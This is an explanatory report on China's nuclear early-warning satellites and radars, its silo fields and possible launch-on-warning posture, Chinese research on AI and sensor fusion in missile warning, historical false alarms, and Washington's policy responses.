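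The present system has two layers. The first consists of infrared satellites. China calls them communications technology test satellites, abbreviated TJS in Chinese, and American officials also call them Huoyan-1, or "Fire Eye". Cheng lists three that analysts believe are for warning (TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6), and the Pentagon thinks two launches in 2024 and early 2025 probably brought the total to five. They orbit in step with the Earth's rotation, so each constantly watches the same large region, but they lose sight of a missile once its engines stop.

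The second layer is a set of large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish. They can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away and measure their paths, so they can check a satellite's alert and help to show where the warheads will land. Cheng names five sites:

| Site | Province or region | Part of China |
|---|---|---|
| Huanan County | Heilongjiang | Far north-east |
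| Yiyuan County | Shandong | East, near the Yellow Sea |
| Linan District | Zhejiang | East, near the East China Sea |
| Near Pingliang | Gansu | Centre-north |
| Korla | Xinjiang | West |

Missiles from the American Midwest would approach over the Arctic and Siberia, while missiles from submarines in the Pacific would come from the east. The sites in Heilongjiang and eastern China are the best placed for those routes.

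Radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, which shortens China's warning time. A warhead from the United States might be about 1,100 kilometres up when a Chinese radar first detected it. By geometry, it would then be just under 4,000 kilometres away, and it would arrive about ten minutes later. A radar well ahead of the target on the missile's path would give a few more minutes of warning. The United States has such radars in Greenland and Britain, facing Russia, but all five sites on Cheng's list are inside China.

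### From a warning to a launch

To launch on warning, China needs missiles that already carry warheads and can leave their silos within minutes, and a way for a leader to receive the warning and order a launch in time.

In an attack with land-based American missiles, a Chinese command centre might have the satellite alert by about the fourth minute. Radars would confirm the attack at about the 20th minute, and the warheads would land at about the 30th. If Chinese missiles need as long to get clear as American ones, the leader must decide by the 23rd minute, about three minutes after confirmation. Hans Kristensen, whom Cheng cites, also expects such a posture to allow only a couple of minutes for deliberation.

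If China gave up dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a leader who trusted the satellites alone would have about 19 minutes instead of three. Against a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away, which arrives in 14 minutes, even the satellite alert would leave only about three minutes. Chinese hopes that AI can tell real attacks from false alarms could also weaken dual phenomenology, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

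The Rocket Force has practised parts of the sequence. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon took this as a sign that the force can launch a group of silo missiles rapidly. In a November 2021 exercise, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the crews to fire from their current position. The Chinese account of the exercise does not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

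The case that China already has a launch-on-warning posture is weakest on warheads. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, announcing a talk by Tong Zhao, noted that storing warheads apart from missiles delays retaliation by hours or possibly days. SIPRI's estimate of about 34 deployed warheads would leave at least about two-thirds of the 100 or more loaded silo missiles without one, so China could not launch those missiles on warning.

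Command is harder to observe. China restated its staged alert procedure to a treaty conference in April 2026, promising a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". The procedure assumes a crisis that builds over time. Launching on warning would leave only minutes for the last stages, and Xi Jinping would have to be reachable throughout. Xi could shorten the process by letting commanders launch without a further order, but Cheng thinks this is unlikely because Xi has dismissed Rocket Force leaders so often.

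### How analysts judge the evidence

The main assessments differ less about what China has built than about whether it has started to use it in a new way.

| Source | Capability | Posture |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense, December 2025 | China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an early-warning counterstrike | China will probably refine and practise it for the rest of the decade |
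| Logan and Saunders, 2025 | All three elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture are in place | No apparent shift yet |
| Cheng, December 2025 | China is actively acquiring the sensors and connecting them to its silos | Adoption is likely, and no first use still holds |
| Kristensen and colleagues, July 2026 | Sensors and silos are growing, but images show no widespread loading | The evidence does not necessarily show a formal shift |

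Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, look for three elements of a launch-on-warning capability: sensors that can detect and track an attack, forces that can launch at short notice, and a command system that can process the warning and send out orders. They conclude that China has all three in basic form. But a government can have these capabilities and still plan to wait for the first explosion before launching, and they see no sign that the PLA has changed its plans.

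The Pentagon's December 2025 report describes China as still working towards a launch-on-warning capability, which is more cautious than news reports of a new system might suggest. No newer edition had appeared by mid-November 2026, when El Cronista still treated this one as the latest.

These sources also rely on one another. Cheng uses Pentagon and Defense Intelligence Agency reports and an earlier summary of Logan and Saunders's study, while Kristensen and colleagues take the satellite count and the figure for loaded silos from the Pentagon. Kristensen and colleagues warn that estimates repeated in this way can come to seem better established than they are. If the Pentagon has overestimated the number of loaded silos, several of the other assessments will contain the same error.

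Cheng concludes from several indicators that China's no-first-use policy survives. Official papers still state the policy, most recently in November 2025. Its Chinese critics remain a minority, and the exercises Cheng reviewed begin with a nuclear attack on China. China has put more warheads on missiles and raised the readiness of some units, but Cheng thinks it did both to be able to retaliate faster.

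Launching on warning could be compatible with China's no-first-use pledge, since the enemy would have fired first. But if the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating.

### Why silos reassure one side and alarm the other

A better search tool, with or without AI, can expose mobile launchers, but it doesn't make silos any easier to find, because satellites have already photographed them. A country that doubts it can keep hiding its mobile launchers might therefore reasonably put some of its missiles in silos, even though their known locations make them seem an odd choice for a government that fears a disarming strike.

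The large number of silos makes up for the lack of concealment. Suppose 100 of the 320 desert silos contain missiles and an attacker sends two warheads to each target. An attacker who knew which silos were loaded would need 200 warheads, but one who did not would have to target all 320 silos with 640 warheads. The empty silos therefore protect the loaded ones, even before China has built enough missiles to fill them all.

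Silos also suit a force that intends to fire quickly, because crews do not have to drive anywhere and solid-fuel missiles need no fuelling before launch. Kristensen and colleagues list other probable motives, including getting past missile defences, keeping pace with the United States, Russia and India, and gaining national prestige.

American planners can't tell from the same photographs which missile a closed silo contains, so they have to consider what the silos could hold. If each held one DF-31 with a single warhead, the three fields would add 320 warheads. If each held a DF-41, which can probably carry three, they would add 960. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that China seemed to be considering silos for the DF-41.

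The planner also knows that a silo missile is most useful if fired early. China could fire early in response to a warning or in a first strike, and a drill that launches several missiles in quick succession is good practice for both. The two variables in Jervis's theory both worsen the security dilemma here. Accurate warheads give the advantage to an attack on silos, and an observer cannot tell a defensive silo from an offensive one. An American who assumes the worst will want more warheads to target the silos, and a larger American force gives China more reason to launch on warning.

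Kristensen and colleagues are less alarmed. The United States and Russia both keep silo missiles ready to launch on warning and say this makes the balance more stable, so it would be reasonable for China to want the same. They add that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less anxious about losing it and less likely to overreact in a crisis. That would be true of a force that could survive an attack, but it is less clear for one whose survival depends on a leader deciding to launch within three minutes.

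### What satellite images cannot show

Photographs can show silos, radars and submarines at their piers, but nobody outside China can see whether a battalion on "high alert duty" has nuclear warheads or is training with dummies. Crews at the silo fields probably fit the warheads on site, so this step, the most important one for launch on warning, may take place underground. The images also don't show who may order a launch, how many sensors must confirm an attack first, or whether the leader would choose to wait.

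China's leaders may not have settled some of these questions themselves. They could connect a few silos to the warning system and operate the rest as before, or build the system now and decide later how to use it. The purges in the Rocket Force add to the doubt, because a leader who distrusts the generals has reason to keep warheads away from them, whatever the equipment allows.

Human sources cannot easily replace photographs either. According to Zhao, many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy themselves (Semafor, *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, May 2026).

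## Engineering studies of AI in missile warning

Satellite photographs show where China has built its warning radars, but not the software that turns radar and infrared signals into an alarm. Engineers at Chinese military institutes publish some of the research behind such software. These papers are easier to follow with an account of how a warning system operates, and the most detailed public accounts describe American and Soviet systems.

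### From a hot plume to a report

A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction divides missile warning into detection, discrimination and notification. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) goes point by point through the redacted copy that the command released in 2018. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies, and notification means telling the command centres. The command can adjust the system's sensitivity but accepts that false reports will never disappear.

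A rocket's exhaust contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which shine brightly at infrared wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the same gases in the cold air below absorb most of the sunlight at those wavelengths, so a warning satellite sees the plume against a dark Earth. But the air also hides the missile until it reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres at the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 at the longer one. Designers therefore give up part of the first minute of warning to avoid false alarms.

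Sunlight reflecting off high clouds can still look like a plume. Soviet designers pointed their satellites at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. American Defense Support Program satellites looked down on the whole Earth. Each swept a line of about 6,000 detectors across it every ten seconds, and its onboard computer filtered out most of the natural background and sent only about half a per cent of the data to the ground. A second satellite at a different angle provides a further check, because a cloud rarely reflects sunlight towards both at once. Two lines of sight also fix the plume's position in three dimensions.

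Computers then use radar measurements to project the missile's path to the area where its warheads could land. This projection can mislead officers even when every measurement is correct. In March 1980, American sensors detected missile launches from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. The launches were not unusual, but the projected area for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, a call in which senior officers at the command posts decide whether an attack is real. Odom (1980) reported the episode to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. Five months earlier, a radar in Oregon had registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat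 Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

Operators then pass on the result by data link and by voice. For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, American commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Operators who issue these regional warnings must take two actions to release a message, such as pressing a button twice, but in a crisis the site commander may drop the second action. For an attack on North America, the command insists that the warning be unambiguous. Hayes finds this unrealistic because real-world information is usually degraded.

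### Where machine learning comes in

FAS (2025) reports that participants at its workshop thought AI was immature but already present in parts of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. One reason is the volume of data. Hayes writes that crews at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the American infrared satellites, see six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, while hundreds may fly in a day during a war like those in Ukraine and Iran.

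According to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2020), a trained program could recognise launches in raw sensor data, find connections in large, mixed collections of intelligence, and look for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. SIPRI also describes two experiments that show how such programs can fail. In one, researchers changed a picture in ways people could not see, and the program mislabelled the object in it. In the other, they made pictures that looked meaningless to people, but the program identified a familiar object with more than 99 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved a great deal in the decade or so since those experiments. Missile warning remains difficult because engineers have to train their programs on tests, space launches and simulations.

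Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom gathered Chinese papers on these problems for the Jamestown Foundation in April 2026. Researchers affiliated with the PLA and its Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and reviewed ways to suppress them. Three other researchers proposed combining several scans before accepting a detection. In methods of this kind, the computer predicts the small area where a faint object should appear next, and treats the object as real only if later scans find it there. If random noise puts a false point in that area once in 100 scans, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. Three scans take 30 seconds if each takes ten. An error with a lasting cause, such as sunlight on a cloud, may still appear in all three.

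Several of the papers apply sensor fusion, also called data fusion, to incoming missiles. Researchers from units at the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a fused system to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Papers from 2017 and 2018 combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics in one AI-assisted model that gives a single result.

Such papers show research interest, but Chinese command centres may use none of these methods. Saalman points out that most of what outsiders know about the structure of China's nuclear command comes from secondary sources. China may adopt these methods sooner than the United States. It is still building much of its warning system and has fewer old computers to work around, so it may be more open to new technology, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*.

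### Missed attacks and false ones

The largest review of this literature is Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), a preliminary survey of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy from universities, military academies and weapons institutes. Most of them methodically explored modest improvements to existing equipment. Richter and Tom summarise its finding that the Chinese authors, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with false negatives.

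In an interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, Saalman traced this concern to a long-standing fear that a new technology or a precision strike could catch China off guard. Chinese planners also recognised that someone might set off a false alarm by feeding their systems false information, which was one reason for China's interest in quantum encryption. The journals seldom discussed keeping a human in the loop.

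The count of 904 measures only what engineers wrote about, and an engineer who designs a detector naturally focuses on the targets it misses. The review also predates the silo fields. The papers on false-alarm suppression that Richter and Tom describe appeared between 2019 and 2021, so Chinese engineers may have paid more attention to false alarms as China's own warning satellites began to work. In 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily* cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation.

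### What an alarm is worth

How much a leader should trust an alarm depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a sensor checks for an attack every ten minutes, and an attack is under way in one check out of ten million, or about once in 190 years. Also suppose the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000, or about once in two years. These numbers are invented because governments keep the real ones secret.

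Let p be the chance of an attack before the alarm, d the share of attacks the sensor detects, and f its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is:

p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With these numbers, one would expect one attack and 100 false alarms in ten million checks, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real, even though the sensor is very good.

A second sensor of the same quality changes this, but how much depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

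| When the system reports an attack | Attacks missed | False alarms in ten million checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 1% | 100 | about 1% |
| Either of two sensors raises an alarm | 0.01% | 200 | about 0.5% |
| Both do, and their errors are independent | 2% | 0.001 | about 99.9% |
| Both do, and 1% of false alarms affect both | 2% | 1 | about 50% |

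A planner who feared missed attacks above all would act on an alarm from either sensor and miss almost none. Compared with relying on one sensor, waiting for both doubles the share of attacks missed, from 1 to 2 per cent, but makes an alarm far more believable. That gain depends on the sensors rarely being fooled by the same thing. If one false alarm in 100 has a cause that fools both, a double alarm is as likely to be false as real.

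In a crisis, a leader might put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand. A single alarm would then raise that estimate to 99 per cent. The alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 99,000 whatever the starting estimate, so the extra certainty comes entirely from the leader's own judgement of the situation, which may be wrong. If the real chance were still one in ten million, 99 out of 100 such alarms would be false, but the leader would be 99 per cent sure that each one was real.

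Better software therefore makes less difference in a crisis than its designers might hope. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise the chance that a single alarm was real from 1 to 9 per cent in peacetime, but only from 99 to 99.9 per cent in the crisis. Few leaders would act differently at 99.9 per cent than at 99 per cent.

### One verdict or two

Dual phenomenology keeps the evidence from satellites and radars separate, while sensor fusion combines it to give officers a single answer. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion is fast, reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, and keeps working if a sensor fails. It could also catch an attack that each sensor detects too faintly to raise an alarm alone.

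The danger is that strong evidence from one sensor can outweigh the absence of evidence from the other. Suppose the satellites raise an alarm, but the radars find nothing when the warheads should be in view. With the numbers above, that result cuts the odds of an attack about a hundredfold, which leaves a chance of one in 10,000 in peacetime and about 50 per cent in the crisis. If a program gave the leader only the 50 per cent figure, the leader would not know that one kind of sensor had found nothing, whereas officers who followed dual phenomenology would not treat the attack as real.

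Fusion can also create shared errors. Suppose AI makes each sensor's false alarms ten times rarer, but a fifth of those that remain affect both sensors because one model interprets the data from both. The chance that a double alarm is real is then about 33 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the table, even though each sensor has improved.

The wish for an earlier warning also creates a temptation to rely almost entirely on satellites. No software can help a radar detect a warhead before it rises above the radar's horizon, so combining satellite and radar data could give China's leader a much earlier assessment only if the radar data counted for very little.

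Richter and Tom think China probably prefers technical remedies for false alarms to rules that would slow its response. They point out that the 2020 edition of a PLA textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, stresses rapid response and has very little on false alarms. China's National Defense University also published praise for a Rocket Force research official who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. Richter and Tom would reconsider if they saw signs that officers treat fused sensor results only as advice when assessing an attack, that separate algorithms handle each kind of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more.

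They concede that nobody can be very confident about this, and their conclusion rests heavily on the absence of a two-sensor rule from Chinese journals. Launch procedures are among a nuclear state's closest secrets, so the journals would probably not mention such a rule even if one existed. The American instruction became public only after a legal request, seven years after the command issued it. Work on fusion also does not show that China has abandoned separate checks. The American station that runs the infrared satellites fuses their data before it reports a launch, and the radars then provide a separate check.

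### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, displays at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The attack appeared at four centres at once, so it did not look like a local glitch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. All four had received the same error from the computers of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live display, and engineers could never reproduce exactly how this happened, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

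Officers called off the alert within minutes, after checking the raw satellite data and the radars, which showed no attack. This error arose in the computers that gathered the sensors' reports. Fusion software would also sit between the sensors and the officers, so the 1979 case is a strong argument for letting officers see each sensor's data separately.

Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates gave the time as three in the morning, but Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before nine. Gates may have conflated two alarms. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, did receive an early-morning call about an apparent submarine missile off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's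 "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

On 3 June 1980 the displays showed two attacking missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts showed different numbers. A NORAD computer was inserting the digit 2 into routine messages that should have reported zero launches. Bomber crews started their engines before officers again found no sign of an attack in the sensor data. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that engineers could not reproduce the failure in tests. The inconsistent numbers helped officers recognize the error, and a program that combined them into one estimate would have hidden the inconsistency.

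The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began in the sensor. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the sun, a new warning satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds towards the satellite, and the system reported five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

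The arithmetic supports Petrov's reasoning. Tension was high at the time, as Forden and colleagues stress, so suppose the alarm alone implied a 99 per cent chance of attack. If only one real attack in 1,000 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms were usually that small, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. Designers could build this reasoning into software, but it depends on what kind of attack they expect. Chinese strategists who fear limited American nuclear use could not dismiss five missiles as easily as Petrov did.

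In January 1995 Russian radars detected a rocket launched from an island off Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but Forden and colleagues show that it closely resembled an American Trident missile. The first two stages fell away below the radars' horizon. The burnt-out third stage trailed the fourth at about the distance of a Trident's discarded first stage, and the fourth burned at the height and speed of a Trident's second stage. The rocket also crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, where a nuclear explosion in space could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

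President Boris Yeltsin activated the case that linked him to his military advisers, and officers tracked the rocket for about ten minutes. Forden and colleagues think the alert ended because Russia's satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. The radar computers almost certainly worked as their programmers intended, because the rocket matched the pattern of a Trident. A machine-learning system trained to recognise Tridents from similar radar data could easily have made the same match.

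Satellite data helped reassure officers in 1979, 1980 and 1995, but caused the false alarm in 1983. In each case the correction came from a source that did not share the fault. Governments tended to fix only the fault that had just occurred. After the 1979 false alarm, the Pentagon built a separate training facility, but a failed chip caused another false alarm seven months after the first. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently launched a second group of satellites to view the missile fields from another angle.

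### Whether better warning would calm a crisis

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) makes the hopeful case that AI would give leaders more time and fewer false alarms, but also warns that a model might report an attack that is not happening. Even a small time saving would matter to China. If its leader has about three minutes between radar confirmation and the last moment to launch, software that assesses the radar track one minute faster would give the leader a third more time to think. Better tracking could also show quickly that a missile is heading elsewhere, as in the Kurile case.

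A leader might not use the time to wait. Launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, but a country that waits through a real attack may lose its missiles. If the leader thinks the false launch is nine times as bad as losing the missiles, launching makes sense once the chance of attack exceeds 90 per cent. If the leader thinks it is 999 times as bad, the chance has to exceed 99.9 per cent. In the crisis example, a single alarm puts the chance at 99 per cent, which would justify launching by the lower standard but not by the higher one. A country whose weapons would survive an attack can more safely adopt the higher standard.

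The Soviet Union's Perimetr system, deployed in 1985, was meant to make it easier for leaders to wait in a different way. If someone had switched it on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and the link to the General Staff was dead, Perimetr would hand the decision to retaliate to officers in a deep bunker. A leader who trusted it had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to keep an automated system of this kind alongside launch on warning.

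Critics of AI in missile warning argue that faster detection will not give leaders more time to think. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Dennis Phua points out that computers can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still need time to judge what it means. Meanwhile, they may take precautions that look like preparations for an attack. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter of "a tremendous danger". When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with their own, an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

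AI could also give leaders false confidence, a worry that the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* extends beyond the launch decision to all the information they receive. People's tendency to defer to machines would make the problem worse. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a state that fears falling behind in AI may put more of it into its nuclear forces, or adopt launch on warning to protect a deterrent it no longer trusts.

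These arguments apply to different parts of the system. Software that removes glint and noise from one sensor's data, without altering the other's, reduces false alarms at little risk. Software that merges the two sensors' data into a single verdict can hide the disagreements that officers most need to see, and is much harder to justify in a force that must fire within minutes. *The Science of Military Strategy* favours keeping missiles on high alert, so China's use of the second kind would be worrying. But most of China's warheads are apparently still in storage, which for now limits the damage a false alarm could do.

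### How it could look from Washington

An American planner could read the same Chinese papers as evidence that China might launch nuclear weapons quickly on warning of an attack. The planner could point to silos that need early warning to survive, drills that fire several missiles in quick succession, and engineers trying to make recognition faster and more automatic. On this reading, American forces risk provoking a nuclear launch whenever they fire a missile that resembles a nuclear one or fly a kind of mission that a Chinese model was not trained on. The planner might also want to be able to destroy the silos sooner.

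A planner preparing for a war over Taiwan might instead see China's early warning system as a shield. The PLA's textbook includes cruise missiles and stealth aircraft in strategic early warning, along with ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom think the PLA wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft so that it can shoot them down, because their low heat and unpredictable paths make them a poor basis for a nuclear launch. A network that tracked them would protect Chinese bases against American conventional strikes, and a government that felt better protected might take greater risks. American regional and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes warns that a fault in the shared equipment could affect both. If China also combines the two more closely, a false report that is tolerable in air defence could reach the officers responsible for nuclear weapons.

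Others in Washington might welcome the research as a step towards a safer force. A Chinese launch on a false alarm would be aimed at the United States, which therefore has a strong interest in Chinese officers being able to recognise false alarms. The same argument led the Clinton administration to propose a joint centre in Moscow to share early-warning data with Russia. Forden thought the centre would do little good, because Russia would never believe that the United States would pass on signs of an American attack. He argued that any help had to increase Russia's confidence in its own sensors. By that standard, China would gain most from better satellites and radars under its own control, and a planner who saw the network as a shield would oppose helping China to build them.

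## How Washington has read and answered China's build-up

In 2021, the year outside analysts found the silo fields, the head of US Strategic Command called China's build-up a "strategic breakout". In arms control, a breakout usually means suddenly exceeding an agreed limit. China had never accepted a limit, so the term conveyed surprise more than an accusation that it had broken an agreement. The command's leaders have also described the build-up's speed and scale as "breathtaking", according to The Washington Times (2025).

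American officials still describe China's build-up as a "breakout". Lopez reports in *Department leader says nuclear triad must be upgraded to meet dual threat* that Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear deterrence, repeated the term to a House subcommittee in March 2026. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* quotes a speech in which the State Department's top arms control official spoke of the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile.

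The Pentagon has been less consistent about launch on warning. Its 2020 report on the Chinese military said that the PLA intended to adopt that posture, and its 2022 report said that the PLA was implementing it. In December 2025 it wrote only that China had probably made progress towards the capability, although China had by then built more silos and launched more warning satellites. Many of the latest figures also stop in late 2024 or early 2025, as War on the Rocks points out, so an official who cites them in late 2026 is using data that is almost two years old.

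### Two nuclear peers

The idea that has most shaped American policy is that the United States must deter two large nuclear powers at once. The Strategic Posture Commission, twelve experts appointed by both parties in Congress, argued in 2023 that the country would soon face two nuclear peers, Russia and China. It recommended preparing to put reserve warheads on existing missiles, fielding more regional nuclear weapons, and building defences against limited "coercive" attacks by either country. The United States has since taken steps towards all three.

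Two former members of the commission, Marshall Billingslea and Rose Gottemoeller, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 10 December 2025. Billingslea, an arms control envoy in the first Trump administration, said China was on pace to deploy as many strategic warheads as the United States by 2035, "if not sooner", according to New Kerala's *US Senate Alarm*. To match the roughly 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed, China would have to add about 115 a year for ten years, somewhat more than its 2020–2024 average, and deploy every warhead it had. Billingslea also said China was moving faster than earlier briefings had indicated. Two weeks later the Pentagon reported a "slower rate of production" in 2024, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

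When senators also asked about AI, Billingslea warned that launch on warning created "sort of a hair trigger kind of environment", and that AI outside full human control could cause real problems. Launch on warning leaves little time to decide even without AI, and the United States has faced similar time pressure for decades. Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state, wanted the two governments to work out what keeping a person in the loop means in practice.

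In April 2026, Kadlec argued in *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (2026) that China wanted a force of this size because it could provide "a spectrum of nuclear options" for keeping the United States out of a war and forcing a settlement on Chinese terms. In Glaser's terms, this describes a greedy state more than a fearful one. Kadlec did not discuss whether American sensors, accurate warheads or missile defences might have frightened China into building. Anyone who shares his view will see each new silo as further evidence of ambition.

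Other parts of the administration have taken a milder tone. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 promises to focus on "strategic stability" and de-escalation with Beijing and does not mention China's nuclear forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Yet Kadlec cited the same strategy as recognising an unprecedented threat from two nuclear peers. He may have been drawing on a classified version, or reading his own office's view into the public one.

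### A review without a published result

The Biden administration revised its guidance for nuclear war planning before leaving office. In a public report in November 2024, the Pentagon wrote that the United States "confronts multiple nuclear competitors", according to the Congressional Research Service. In the guidance, President Biden told the Pentagon to keep evaluating whether the force needed to change, but he left the decision about numbers to the next administration.

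Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the Trump administration would not conduct a formal nuclear posture review because the 2018 review was still good. His office and Strategic Command began a smaller "nuclear strategy review" instead. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang 2026) quotes Kadlec as saying that this review would examine the "two-peer problem" and offer a first real opportunity to evaluate the threat. In *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues 2026), five specialists, several of whom had recommended such an exercise, call it a "close hold mini review".

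On 5 August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said the review would recommend more options for limited nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Neither said whether the United States would deploy more strategic warheads. NBC News reported the same day that the review would play down "damage limitation", the long-standing requirement that American forces be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they launch.

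Whether the United States needs more warheads depends largely on whether its forces must be able to destroy China's missiles. If they must, the 350 new silos create a need for about 700 more warheads, at two per silo, but if they only have to retaliate, the silos create no such need. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that without the requirement to destroy missiles, known as damage limitation, the United States would have no plausible reason to expand its arsenal in response to China's growth. It adds that the requirement encourages China and Russia to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons arrive.

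Advocates of a larger force reply that the United States might have to fight China and Russia at the same time or one after the other, and would still need to deter whichever it was not yet fighting. Even under a policy of pure retaliation, a president who had used many warheads against one country would need a reserve for the other. That reserve must be larger when there are more enemies to deter, but it need not grow each time one of them builds another silo.

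Colby also came close to accepting mutual vulnerability with China, which American governments have declined to do. He said that since both countries have nuclear weapons, neither will be able to "absolutely dominate". Chinese officials have long asked the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, and a formal American statement would address their fear of a disarming strike. The review's plan for more limited options could instead add to the fears of the Chinese strategists whom Fravel and colleagues studied, who were increasingly worried about small American nuclear attacks.

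Some Republicans in Congress are likely to resist a retreat from nuclear superiority. One staff member told NBC that the study could hardly be further from President Trump's stated position. The Pentagon had still not published the review by 24 November, when Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked for a classified briefing on it and answers by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

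### More warheads on existing missiles

The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Within days the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said it was ready to put more warheads on its Minuteman III missiles and make all its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again if ordered, according to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*. The United States had converted 30 of its 76 B-52s to carry only conventional weapons.

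The United States could add 800 warheads by loading three instead of one on each of its 400 deployed Minuteman missiles. The Navy could also reopen the four missile tubes it closed on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. That would make room for 56 more Trident missiles, which can carry up to eight warheads each, or 448 in total. Together the two steps could nearly double the roughly 1,370 warheads that the United States has deployed on ballistic missiles.

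These are upper limits. il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* notes that some Minutemen would need a different front section to carry several warheads, and that the warheads might not be available immediately. Bombers would be the quickest and cheapest to convert, since they need little more than wiring and switches. Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reports that in March 2026 the Air Force tested a Minuteman with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way down.

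By August, Congress had paid for work to reopen the submarine tubes and had ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra Minuteman warheads. The administration had not announced a decision to load them. The 800 warheads would be about enough to aim two at each of China's new silos. Loading them would also reverse the move to single warheads, which officials had considered more stabilising.

### The sea-launched cruise missile

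The Navy is developing SLCM-N, a nuclear cruise missile that ships or submarines could carry close to a regional war. Kadlec expects a limited number to be ready in the early 2030s. He argues that it would give the president a regional nuclear weapon that can survive attack and does not depend on an ally's permission to host it. He justifies it by pointing to Russian and Chinese stockpiles of short-range nuclear weapons.

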